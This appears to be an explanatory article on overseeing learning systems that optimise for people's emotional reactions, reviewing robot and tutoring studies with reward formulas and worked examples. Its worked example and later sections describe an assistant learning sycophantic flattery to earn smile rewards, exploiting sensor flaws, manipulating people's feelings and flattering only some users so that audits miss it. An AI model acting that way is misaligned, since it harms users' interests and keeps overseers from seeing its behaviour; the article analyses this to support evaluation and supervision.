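# Interpreting and overseeing learning systems that optimise for the emotional responses their actions provoke

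## How emotional reactions become a training signal

Some machine-learning systems learn from the emotional reactions they provoke in people. A robot may learn to repeat whatever made a child smile. A social network's ranking software may learn to favour posts that collect heart emoji, and a chatbot may learn to give the kind of answer that gets a thumbs-up. In each case, the developers have turned a trace of someone's reaction into a number and set a learning procedure to increase that number. Such a trace is an *affective signal* ("affect" is psychologists' term for feeling and mood). An *affect-optimising system* is one that learns to increase an affective signal that its own actions provoke.

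*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) dates the spread of computer systems that deal with emotion from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rosalind Picard published *Affective Computing*. Much of the work since then has tried to recognise emotion. Learning from emotion poses a separate difficulty, because the quantity that the system learns to increase lies partly inside other people, where the designers cannot observe it and the system's actions can change it. As a result, the system sometimes behaves in ways that nobody chose and that its designers struggle to explain.

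### The feedback loop

When a household assistant with a screen and a camera answers a question, the answer is its action. The person who asked feels something about the answer, perhaps relief and irritation together, but expresses only part of that feeling, through a smile, a tap on a button or the tone of the next remark. A sensor or a form converts what the person expressed into a number, such as 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. This number is the *reward*, which training tries to maximise. The learning procedure then adjusts the *policy*, the learned rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation, so that actions that brought high rewards become more frequent in similar situations. The interaction may also change the person slightly before the next round.

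Designers usually care about more than the next smile, so the mathematics adds up the rewards over a whole encounter. The standard expression for expected total reward is:

J(π) = E[ r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γ^(T−1)·r(T) ]

Here π is the policy, r(1) is the reward at the first step, and T is the number of steps in the encounter. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0, only the immediate reaction matters, and when it is near 1, the whole conversation does. E is the average over everything random, such as which person turns up, which action the policy picks and how the person reacts. J(π) is a single score for the policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest score.

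Each r in that expression is a recorded number, and no symbol represents the feeling itself. An action provokes a feeling, the feeling produces an outward sign, and the sensor or form records that sign as a number. The learning procedure uses only the action and the number, so if an action reliably brings high numbers, the policy moves towards it, whatever the person felt or showed. Because the person carries the effects of one step into the next, a policy can also gain reward later by changing the person now, a gain known as the *influence incentive*.

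### Kinds of affective signal

Some signals are *shown*, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, heart rate and sweat, which cameras, microphones and wristbands can record. People can produce these signals without meaning to, although they often put on a smile deliberately. Farina notes in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, a philosophical essay on automated emotion recognition, that people read one another's emotions in daily life from faces, behaviour and testimony, and that laboratories add skin and brain measurements.

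Other signals are *reported*: an emoji under a post, a thumb up or down, a star rating. People choose whether to send these, and most usually don't, so the data comes only from those who do. A third group is *inferred from text*, as when a program scores how pleased or upset the next message in a conversation sounds. The last group is *simulated*. A user simulator, usually a language model, plays the user and supplies the reaction, sometimes as an explicit mood score. In that case nobody feels anything, and the signal is one program's assessment of another's output.

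A thumbs-up records approval, which is only loosely an emotion. Someone may press it because the answer was correct, because it was funny, or out of habit. It belongs among affective signals because being pleased is one reason people press it, and because training on it can reward pleasing people, just as training on smiles can. But it would claim too much to say, without qualification, that a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups is "learning from emotion".

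### Systems that only look similar

Ifländer and colleagues distinguish between systems that detect emotion, systems that elicit it, and systems that hold sustained interactions with a person. A program that scans job applicants' faces and labels them "nervous" is in the first group. An applicant may lose the job because of its mistakes, but its training does not reward it for making applicants nervous. It would become an affect-optimising system only if its own actions provoked the expressions and its training used those expressions as reward.

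Agents with artificial emotions are harder to classify. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, filmed the faces of five people as each drove a virtual car around a simulated maze for about eleven minutes. They trained a neural network to predict, from the view ahead of the car, how likely the driver was to be smiling. A self-driving agent then used this prediction as a kind of built-in delight. At each moment, it steered in the direction with the best combined score for imitating human driving and predicted smiling. The agent drove for 80 seconds on average before a collision, compared with 53 for imitation alone, and covered about 1,060 square metres per run, compared with 730.

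The training signal here comes from drivers' smiles at the maze, and the filming ended before the agent started. No one watches the agent and reacts, so the loop is open and the agent cannot raise its reward by making people smile.

### Felt, shown, measured, wanted

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on six emotions for "the common view" that each emotion has a facial configuration reliable and specific enough to diagnose it. One pooled analysis in the review covers 76 studies and 4,487 people. The expected configuration appeared in about 22 percent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 percent across the emotions, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion was 0.31. These results are better than chance but weak by the criteria the reviewers adopted.

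The inference also fails in the other direction, because people smile for reasons other than happiness. The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips, is reputed to be the genuine one. In two field studies of winning judo fighters that Barrett and colleagues describe, 8 of 55 winners produced it in the first and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. Small children also smile and say thank you when a smiling stranger hands them a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present. A later commentary, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, found no empirical article that unanimously supported the Duchenne smile as a sign of felt pleasure and nothing else. A robot that learns from people's faces may itself be an audience, so some of the smiles it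 records may be merely polite.

Psychologists disagree about how weak the link is between emotions and their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies again and found the full predicted expression in 13 percent of cases, 23 percent when they also counted partial ones, and a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of "amusement" in its main count for happiness.

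Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 means that one quantity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other, which is respectable for a psychological finding but poor for judging what one person feels at one moment. A learner that pools thousands of reactions can average away much of the noise. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* supports this. It analysed reactions to 2,185 short videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that facial movements predicted the average experience a video evoked with remarkable accuracy, although individuals varied a great deal. So smiles may be a fair guide to which of two jokes amuses a crowd but a bad guide to whether a particular listener is amused. A system that adapts to each user separately has to rely on these less reliable individual readings.

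The sensor adds its own errors. Barrett and colleagues report that software for coding facial movements agrees with expert human coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 competition on less controlled images, its accuracy fell below 83 percent. The software may have improved since then, but detecting a smile accurately does not show whether the person is happy. The smile detector that Zadok and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.85 with human coding, which means only that it mostly agreed with people about who was smiling. In *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticise their own field for treating three questions as one: how people produce expressions, how well observers read the feeling behind them, and how observers respond to their outward look.

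Using another signal does not solve this problem. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises in many other states. Researchers most often ask people what they feel, but people must notice the feeling and find words for it, and some cannot. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no objective measure or combination of measures reliably identifies a single emotion. Every check on a smile detector therefore depends at some point on human judgement.

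Farina argues that if engineers solved these problems and could read feelings perfectly, the problem of "knowing too little" would be replaced by one of "knowing too much". Recognising a person's emotion before and after trying to manipulate it helps a manipulator confirm that the attempt worked, and the loop provides that confirmation at every step. On the account of manipulation she adopts, nobody has to intend it, because carelessness about the reasons for an influence is enough. Designers usually want the person to be better off, but a pleased person can be worse off, sometimes through harm that builds up over months.

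### A worked example

Suppose the household assistant can answer with either useful help or flattery, and receives one point of reward each time the camera detects a smile. Useful help benefits the person by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and draws a detected smile 60 percent of the time. Flattery benefits the person by 0.2 and draws a detected smile 80 percent of the time.

Early in training, the system tries both helping and flattering. After a hundred attempts at each, helping has earned about 60 points and flattering about 80, so the learning procedure shifts the policy towards flattery. If p is the share of answers that flatter, the average reward is 0.6 + 0.2p and the average benefit is 0.8 − 0.6p. Because the reward rises with p, training raises p to 1. By then the smile rate has risen by a third and the benefit has fallen by three quarters. This can happen without any software fault,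 because constant flattery is the best policy for the reward the system was given.

The smile is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, and it may have been a reasonable choice. Suppose the system can also give a third kind of answer, a plainly wrong reply that benefits nobody and draws a smile 10 percent of the time. As long as the system gives only wrong or useful replies, smiles distinguish the two very well, and a designer who checked the proxy on those replies would have been satisfied. Smiles become misleading once the system tries flattery, and a perfect camera would not fix this, because the flattered people really do smile. The designers used smiles because they could not measure benefit. If they could, and added it to the reward with a weight w, help would score 0.6 + 0.8w and flattery 0.8 + 0.2w, so help would score higher whenever w exceeded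 one third.

The trait that this assistant has acquired is *sycophancy*: agreeing with people or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

### Why designers may be unable to explain the result

The explanation takes only a paragraph because there are two possible answers and four known numbers. Designers of real systems face more possible answers and don't know the numbers. They must work backwards from odd behaviour to its cause, which is difficult for four reasons.

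The reward depends on people's minds, so even when the assistant's designer knows that people smiled, the designer would have to ask them why, and they may not know. A chess programmer, by contrast, can compute from the board why a move earned its reward.

The measure is imperfect, and a policy can gain reward by exploiting its flaws. If the camera detects smiles best from the front and in good light, remarks that make people turn towards the screen will receive more reward even if they please nobody, and this will be indistinguishable from success in the training record.

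The policy behaves differently with different users. Suppose flattery gets a better reaction than help from only one person in ten, and the policy has learned the cues that identify those people. A designer who reads a sample of conversations will find useful help in nine out of ten, and may attribute the tenth to chance.

Finally, the policy itself is hard to interpret. A modern network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical parameters, and none of them is labelled with a behaviour such as flattery. Engineers can read every parameter and still not know why the assistant praised a bad business plan.

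*Interpretability* is the set of methods that address this last obstacle by finding out what a learned system represents and why it acts as it does. *Evaluation* means putting the system through chosen situations and scoring what it does. A *behavioural audit* is an evaluation done from outside, by comparing outputs under controlled inputs or against a baseline. *Supervision* means that someone with the authority to change, halt or forbid the system, such as an engineer, a company's review board or a regulator, looks at these findings and acts on them. All of these depend on what people choose to look for. For example, an evaluator who scores the household assistant by its smile rate will report an improvement when that rate rises from 60 to 80 percent.

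## Robots taught a task by facial expressions

The household assistant was hard to judge because its designers could measure smiles but not whether people benefited. A robot that sorts cans from boxes is easier to judge because anyone can check whether it sorted them correctly, regardless of how an observer reacts. When such a robot learns from an observer's face, researchers can therefore compare what it inferred about the task with what it should have inferred.

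### Early experiments

In *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) modelled the training of a simulated robot on parenting. The robot learned a task by trial and error in a grid world while a person watched. Software analysed the observer's expressions in real time, using nine stickers on the face. A positive expression added a fixed reward to whatever the robot earned from the task, and a negative one added a fixed punishment.

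A standard learning rule, which the thesis sets out, shows why this might help:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·(r + γ·V(s′) − V(s))

V(s) is the robot's current estimate of future reward from situation s, s′ is the next situation, and α sets the size of each correction. Suppose the task gives a reward only at the goal and every estimate starts at zero. A robot halfway to the goal receives r = 0, moves to a place whose estimate is also zero, and learns nothing from the step. If the observer smiles and a smile counts as a reward of 1, then with α = 0.5, V(s) rises to 0.5 and the robot becomes more likely to come this way again. In the experiment, the robot with a human observer learned its task significantly faster than the robot without one.

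Because Broekens fixed the value of each expression in advance, the experiment tested all parts of the system together. If the robot had learned slowly, the result alone would not have shown whether the software misread the face, the expression did not match the observer's opinion, or the learning rule was flawed. In a later survey of the field, Broekens (2011) listed three unsolved problems: recognising when a user's behaviour is feedback, using that feedback in a robot's learning, and doing so in real time.

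In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), the agent, the program that chooses the actions, learned how to value a user's facial expressions. In a task based on prosthetic arms, a simulated hand had to choose a grip that suited an object and then move forward to grasp it. The agent's only input was the position of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, ten times a second, so it had no information about the object or the grip. The user could press a button that took 5 points from the agent and sent it back to the start. Nothing else carried any reward or penalty, including finishing the grasp or taking a long time, so the value the agent learned for an expression was in effect a forecast of the punishment likely to follow it.

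A second agent received the object and the grip as input, but not the user's face. When every trial brought a new object, the user pressed the button an average of 623.6 times over 15 grasps to train this agent, compared with 137.4 times for the face-valuing agent. The second agent's experience with old objects did not help it with new ones. The face-valuing agent kept switching grips until the user gave a "go ahead" expression, then moved forward.

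Nobody had programmed that behaviour, but it is easy to explain because the agent had so few inputs and only one source of reward. Switching grips carried no penalty as long as the user stayed patient, while moving forward when the user was frowning usually led to a button press. The agent had learned to respond to the user's face but not which grip fits which object, so it would have had no way to choose a grip if the user had looked away. In an easier version with only two grips, the agent that had no input from the user's face did better.

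These results all come from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The user did not know which agent was running, which removes one source of bias, but the experiment cannot show how well the method would work with ordinary facial expressions.

### EMPATHIC

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for agents to learn from implicit feedback, which is reactions that people don't intend as teaching, such as scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. First, a neural network learns a *reaction mapping*, which translates a person's facial and head movements into information about the task, such as a reward of −5 for an event. Then an agent uses the mapping to learn a task whose rewards it cannot observe.

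To train the network, the researchers needed facial expressions paired with events of known value. They built Robotaxi, a game in which a small bus drives around an 8×8 grid. Picking up a passenger earns 6 points, hitting a roadblock loses 1 and hitting a parked car loses 5. They deliberately made the bus drive badly. After each collision or pickup, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a 10 percent chance of choosing again. The researchers added these changes of target because they suspected that surprising people would produce more reactions.

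Seventeen people, mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, each watched three rounds. Each participant began with 12 dollars in poker chips, spent 4 dollars per round to lease a vehicle, and gained or lost chips according to the bus's score. The payment was meant to make participants want what the game rewarded. The researchers also let them choose their vehicle, which affected only its appearance, hoping they would care more about it. The researchers said they were recording reactions "for research purposes" and never asked participants to teach.

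Before training a network, six of the authors tried the task themselves. Each watched recordings of the participants' faces beside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The mean score was 0.209, which for three objects means putting about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Individual averages ranged from −0.176 to 0.569, and only the highest was significantly better than chance after correction for testing six people. The faces therefore contained the information, but most of the six could not extract much of it.

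The network took a short sequence of facial muscle and head movement measurements and output a probability for each of the three reward values. Cui and colleagues left one round from each participant out of training and tested the network on those rounds. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). During training, the network also learned to predict gestures, such as nods and frowns, that two of the authors had marked by hand. When trained without this second task, it still ranked the objects better than chance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207).

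Of the mappings Cui and colleagues tried, only the one from faces to reward values worked. They also trained networks to predict, from the same faces, *optimality*, whether the bus had just made the best available move, and *advantage*, how much worse its move was than the best one. These networks memorised their training examples and never did better on new data than a program that always gives the average answer. The researchers suspect this is because the correct label can change from one step to the next while the face hardly does. Pickups and collisions are easier to tell apart because they usually have uneventful steps between them.

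An agent then has to turn single reactions into behaviour. In Robotaxi there are six ways to assign the three reward values to the three kinds of object, and the agent starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event it multiplies the probability of every assignment m by the probability that the network gives to the reward m implies:

P(m | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, m) · P(m)

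Suppose the bus hits a parked car, and the network uses the observer's face to assign probabilities of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. The agent's probability that parked cars are the worst object rises from one third to one half, and then to about two thirds after a second collision with the same reading. A single misread face does little harm because later ones can outweigh it. The agent always drives to earn the most under the assignment it currently considers most likely.

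Unlike an agent rewarded for smiles, this one plans its route by counting the passengers and collisions it expects, without counting an observer's pleasure. Once it has learned that passengers are good, it gains nothing by amusing anyone. The incentive to influence observers would return if a designer fed the network's output directly to the agent as reward, which the EMPATHIC framework also permits.

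The COVID-19 pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory, so the authors ran the live test at home with ten friends, who were unpaid and did not do the practice round. In nine of the ten sessions, the agent earned more than a policy of random moves would have. In seven, it finished with the highest probability on assignments that put passengers first, which lead to the best driving. Two of the six assignments do this, so random guessing would succeed about a third of the time. In three sessions, the agent became nearly certain that passengers were best. These results are encouraging for such an informal trial, but ten sessions of a simple game do not support a much stronger conclusion.

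The last test applied the mapping to a real robot arm that sorted aluminium cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight prerecorded movements, in which the arm gained 2 points for binning a can, lost 1 for binning any other object, or put nothing in the bin. The network rated how positive each participant's face looked at each moment. The researchers averaged these ratings over each movement and then across participants, and used the averages to rank the eight movements. The ranking matched the true scores with a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034). The network could be used on the new task because its input had never included anything about the bus or the grid. However, it had already trained on these people's faces. The arm itself learned nothing, so the result shows that a mapping can rank behaviour in a second task, but not that it can teach a robot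 to sort.

### The museum experiment

A much larger experiment took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a computer player of a Super Mario game for up to 15 minutes each. They used TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. The trainer presses one key for good and another for bad, and the agent learns to predict which key the trainer would press after each action. It then takes the action it predicts the trainer would rate best.

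The researchers were interested in faces because trainers tend to press keys often at first and rarely later, as the museum visitors did. They told some visitors that the agent would also learn from happy and sad expressions, although it learned only from the key presses. Some visitors saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends who were training their own agents in the same room. Every combination of the two conditions was used, which made four groups, and 498 people remained after the researchers removed unusable sessions.

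A neural network then used two seconds of video around each keypress to predict which key the person had pressed. None of the people in the test videos appeared in the training videos. Accuracy ranged from 62 percent for people who had received neither the instruction nor the leaderboard to 79 percent for those who had received both, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The group with only the leaderboard had the second-highest accuracy. Measurements of 512 points on each face suggest this is because the instruction made people move their mouths more and the leaderboard made almost the whole face livelier.

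The highest accuracy thus came from people who exaggerated for a camera while competing with their families. Someone who just watches a robot at home is closer to the group with 62 percent accuracy.

The researchers simulated learning from facial expressions using recorded sessions rather than live faces. They replaced every keypress in each recording with the network's prediction from the face, then trained a new agent on the altered recording. In the group where the network was 79 percent accurate, the new agent reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 when it learned from the true keypresses, simplified to good or bad. In the other three groups, it did only a little better than an agent trained on random feedback. The simulation was also easier than live learning would be, because the keypresses marked when the face was worth reading. An agent with only a camera would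 have to find those moments itself, which is the first problem on Broekens's list.

The agents' scores also rose early in training and then fell, even when they learned from the actual key presses. Finishing a level was worth 100 points, so running to the right scored well, and visitors taught it quickly. The visitors then grew more ambitious and tried to teach Mario to pick up mushrooms, which scored no points and required the agents to unlearn running to the right. The scores fell because the trainers had stopped caring about them. Cui and colleagues paid their participants according to the bus's earnings to prevent this kind of divergence between the trainers' aims and the score.

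### Why faces mislead a learner

Observers' expressions rarely change at the moment of the event they are reacting to. In Robotaxi, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because an observer can see a collision coming. A learner that credits each expression to what the robot is doing at that moment will therefore often reward the wrong action. TAMER handles delayed feedback by dividing the credit for each keypress among the preceding steps, according to how long people usually take to respond, but this does not help when the reaction comes before the event.

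Observers also react to things other than the robot. Cui and colleagues avoided most of this by seating each participant in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. At the museum, the researchers had to discard facial data from 31 people because of problems such as talking, chewing gum or a covered face. At home, a person might laugh at the radio or at someone else in the room, so a robot would have to work out whether the laugh was a reaction to it.

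Even a reaction to the right event can be ambiguous. In Robotaxi, smiles made up a large share of all gestures but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events, whereas nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems, including face valuing and the self-driving agent that learned from drivers' smiles, assumed that a smile is always positive. On their data, a robot that treated every smile as a reward would have learned very little about driving. They acknowledge that the finding may be specific to their game.

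Faces also convey the direction of an opinion better than its strength. People's reactions looked very similar when the taxi hit a roadblock, which lost 1 point, and when it hit a car, which lost 5, although the difference is important for a taxi. When the researchers started the calculation with a 90 percent belief in an assignment that swapped these penalties, that error was harder to correct than any other they tried.

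People also differ in how they react. The network generally did badly on the same participants whom the human judges had found hard to read, so some of the difficulty lies in the faces rather than the software. A mapping trained on seventeen young people, mostly students of one subject, may fail on older people or people from elsewhere. One person's reactions can also change over time, since an observer who has come to expect bad driving may stop frowning at it. Anyone who knows that a robot adapts to faces can put on expressions to steer it. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot moving through busy corridors, where one person's manipulation could harm others.

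Some recent work uses brain signals instead. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up objects and put them down without hitting obstacles. A program decoded people's neural responses into a continuous reward for the arm. The arm did significantly better than one that received only a *sparse* reward, which comes rarely, and about as well as one that received a *dense* reward, which gives frequent guidance towards the goal. Another paper on the approach, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, appeared in December 2025. Neural signals avoid the problem of polite smiles, but a program still has to decode them and identify which event they concern.

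### Testing the mapping before training on it

Because EMPATHIC has two stages, designers can look for errors before any robot acts on them. The game's rewards are known, so the researchers can take a recording that the network has never seen, find the moment when the bus hit a car, and check whether the network predicted a loss from the observer's face. If it did not, the fault lies in how the network maps faces to rewards, because no policy exists yet.

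Cui and colleagues saw from the test errors that their networks for optimality and advantage had learned nothing useful, and they dropped them. If they had trained an agent on the advantage network without checking it first, the bus would probably have driven oddly, and they would have had to trace the cause back through the planner, the network and seventeen people's faces. The fixed values of the 2007 robot could not be checked in this way.

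The good test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. The held-out recordings came from the same people as the training data, and those people had money at stake and were watching a bus that never learned. An agent that changes its behaviour in response to faces will produce situations and reactions that the recordings do not contain, and Cui and colleagues expect learning to go differently then. Their session with ten friends changed all three conditions at once. Its moderate success is some evidence that the mapping works outside the test conditions, but if the agent had failed, the session could not have shown which change was responsible.

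The check also requires a task with its own score. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to record people's reactions to advertisements, political messages or online content without their consent, and to make the messages more persuasive. That person could still test whether the network predicts purchases or clicks, but would have no measure comparable to the passenger count for whether the people watching were better off.

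## Tutoring and joke-telling robots that adapt to each person

A tutoring robot has to keep a child interested and a joke-telling robot has to make someone laugh, so their goals include the person's reaction, unlike a can-sorting robot's. These robots also learn a separate policy for each person, so their designers have as many policies to explain as there are users.

### Tega, a language tutor

Tega is a furry robot the size of a teddy bear, with a smartphone for a face. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) placed Tega in three preschool classrooms near Boston for two months. Children aged 3 to 5 played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet with Tega as their teammate, while a cartoon toucan in the game taught the words. Each child had up to seven sessions of several minutes.

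A script supplied Tega's hints and its comments on the game. The learned part was the emotional response that Tega added when the child finished a task or ran out of time. A phone on the table ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimates two quantities from a face: *valence*, or how pleasant the expression is, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The policy distinguished 24 situations, which combined three levels of valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had just touched the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. In each situation Tega could do nothing or choose one of six responses, such as excitement ("Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!") or a yawn. The reward was:

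r = 0.4·(valence + 100)/2 + 0.6·engagement

The robot therefore received a reward of 54 when a child had a valence of 50 and an engagement of 40. Each point of engagement added 0.6 to the reward, three times the 0.2 added by each point of valence, and the formula did not include how much Spanish the child learned.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children but analysed only 18. They excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. Tega learned from the reactions of nine of the 18. With the other nine, it kept its starting policy, which mirrored the child's mood and leaned towards negative emotions when the child was wrong or distracted.

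Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = 0.025). Each figure has a standard error of 6, so the rise alone could easily be due to chance, and the evidence is mainly that children's expressions became less positive with the fixed robot. Personalisation may explain the difference, but the learning robot also made random choices on three quarters of its turns in the first session and on a quarter from the third session onwards, so it may just have been less monotonous. A third group, with a robot that always chose at random, would have helped to separate these explanations.

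The children learned some of the Spanish words, mostly the ones they heard most often, such as those for "blue" and "monkey". Gordon and colleagues report this for all the children together, so it is unclear whether the learning robot taught more Spanish than the fixed one.

### Tega, a storyteller

In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) based half of the reward on the child's learning. The children were aged 4 to 6 and were bilingual or learning English. Each had six to eight weekly sessions with Tega over three months. Tega told a story from a picture book, asked questions about it and invited the child to retell it.

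The policy controlled how difficult the language was. Each sentence counted as an action, and there were six kinds: the sentence either did or did not contain a word new to the child, and its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The robot used the values it had learned for these kinds of sentence to choose its next book. There were 20 situations, which combined four levels of facial arousal, measured against the child's own range, with five ways of responding to a question, from silence to a longer unprompted answer. The reward was:

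r = 0.5·engagement + 0.5·learning

The engagement score was 25n when the child answered a question and 25(n − 5) when the child did not, where n is the arousal level from 1 to 4. The liveliest face scored 100 with an answer and −25 without one. The learning score was −100 if nothing in the child's retelling matched the robot's phrases, 0 for an easy match, and 50 or 100 for matches with new words or harder grammar. Park and colleagues included engagement so that the robot would not always pick the hardest book.

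Of the 67 children in the study, 22 had the adaptive robot, 22 had a robot that followed a fixed curriculum, and 23 had no robot. Two children in the fixed-curriculum group moved away before the end. On a picture test of unfamiliar words from the stories, all three groups began with error rates between 74 and 79 percent, about the same as guessing among four pictures. Afterwards the error rate was 51 percent with the adaptive robot, 61 percent with the fixed one and 75 percent with none. The difference between the two robots was significant (p = 0.028).

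This is better evidence of benefit than a rise in smiling, because the word test does not depend on anyone's expression. But the robot adapted to each child's vocabulary and grammar as well as to the child's face, and no group had a robot that adapted to language alone, so the facial signal may have contributed a lot or nothing. Children with the adaptive robot also had higher skin conductance, which Park and colleagues treat as a sign of engagement. But it was already higher during the opening chat, which was the same for both groups, so it may reflect what the children expected from earlier sessions, or a difference between the groups that existed from the start.

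### A robot comedian

Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, rewarded a robot only for smiles and laughter. The robot, a Reeti with a movable face, had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It learned which category to use, including combinations such as a joke with a grimace, and then picked an item from that category at random. It based its choice of category on recognition software's estimates of the probabilities that the listener was currently smiling and laughing. The reward was half the average smile probability plus half the average laughter probability, measured from the punchline to the end of the action.

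Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 actions, lasting 10 to 15 minutes. In one session the robot learned, and in the other it chose at random. Half the students saw the learning robot first.

Overall, the students were no more amused by the learning robot than by the random one. Weber and colleagues then looked at the first session alone, where the 12 students with the learning robot smiled and laughed more than the 12 with the random one (p = 0.02). Those who started with the learning robot also stayed more amused in the second session, when the robot chose at random. Weber and colleagues attribute this to first impressions, but these students may just happen to laugh more easily. Comparing each student's two sessions removes such differences, and it showed no benefit from the learning robot.

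After both sessions, 54 percent of the students preferred whichever robot they had seen last. In some questionnaire answers, students rated the random robot as funnier, which Weber and colleagues attributed to its greater variety. *Multimodal Joke Generation and Paralinguistic Personalization for a Socially-Aware Robot* (Ritschel, Kiderle and colleagues, 2020) describes a later robot from the same group that made up its own jokes and adapted how it delivered them.

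### The person or chance?

One algorithm produces a different policy for each person because it keeps separate estimates for each, and only that person's reactions change them. The language tutor used this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This rule works like the rule for V(s) in the simulated robot of 2007, except that Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for taking action a in situation s, and a′ is the action that follows. Suppose two children have both answered correctly, and in both children's tables excitement has a value of 50 and laughing has a value of 55. Tega tries excitement with each child. The first child beams, giving a reward of 80, and the second looks away, giving a reward of 30. With α = 0.5, and with γ = 0 to simplify the arithmetic, the value of excitement becomes 65 for the first child and 40 for the second. Tega will now usually respond to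 a correct answer with excitement for the first child and with a laugh for the second.

The second child may dislike excited robots, or somebody may have walked past. Many repetitions would settle the question, but these robots had few. The storytelling robot had to learn about 120 combinations of situation and action from roughly 423 sentences per child, so it tried each combination fewer than four times on average. In both Tega studies the policies were still changing when the sessions ended.

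Park and colleagues compared the learned policies for every pair of children and found that the best action in each situation matched at a rate of 0.21, where 1 would mean identical choices. They take this as strong evidence of personalisation. With six possible actions, however, the best actions in two tables of random numbers would match about one time in six (0.17), and more often here, because ties counted as matches. The policies did differ, but policies learned from noise would have differed about as much.

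The comedian robot could settle on one category even faster, because it tried each category once and then chose its current favourite, except for a 10 percent chance of picking at random. Suppose there are only two types of joke and a listener laughs at each half the time. After one try of each, there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one has got a laugh. The robot then favours that type, and has about a 31 percent chance of never trying the other again in its remaining 23 actions. It could therefore end up favouring different jokes for two people with the same sense of humour. In the experiment, some listeners also laughed only after the next action had begun, so the robot could credit the wrong joke.

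*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses resampling to assess whether a learning algorithm has personalised. Tega's designer could run a similar check by simulating many children who all have the same average reactions, with as much random variation as the real ones. The designer would then run the learning algorithm on each simulated child and measure how much the resulting policies differed. If the real children's policies differed no more than these, chance alone could account for the differences.

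### Four ways to read the policy

The language tutor's policy is a table of 168 numbers, one for each of seven actions in each of 24 situations, so its designers can read it directly. When Gordon and colleagues inspected it, they found that the values for negative valence had hardly changed, because the robot never detected a child in a lasting negative mood. If Tega had frowned at an unhappy child, the frown would have come from its starting policy, not from learning. The table does not record why a child reacted as they did. Unless the designers also store how many times the robot tried each action in each situation, they cannot tell whether a value rests on one reaction or fifty.

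The joke-telling robot uses a formula instead of a table, but the formula is just as easy to read. It scores each category as one weight times the smile probability plus another weight times the laughter probability. As Weber and colleagues print it, the formula has no constant term, so doubling both probabilities doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The robot therefore makes the same choice for a slightly amused listener and a very amused one if their smiles and laughter are in the same proportion. The researchers wanted it to be able to treat these listeners differently. Watching the robot tell jokes would probably not have revealed the problem.

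*Splitting the reward* means learning a separate value for each of its parts. Tega would keep one table for valence and another for engagement, and add their values to choose its actions. This would have helped to interpret the effect of the yawn, after which children's valence rose and their engagement fell. If valence rose by 10 points and engagement fell by 5, the reward would change by 0.2 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the yawn would seem, from the total alone, to have done almost nothing. For the storyteller, the split would show whether the robot chose easy books because the child enjoyed them or because the child learned from them. But the method can only separate parts that the designers put into the reward, so it cannot distinguish a polite smile from a happy one or reveal a benefit that the reward leaves out.

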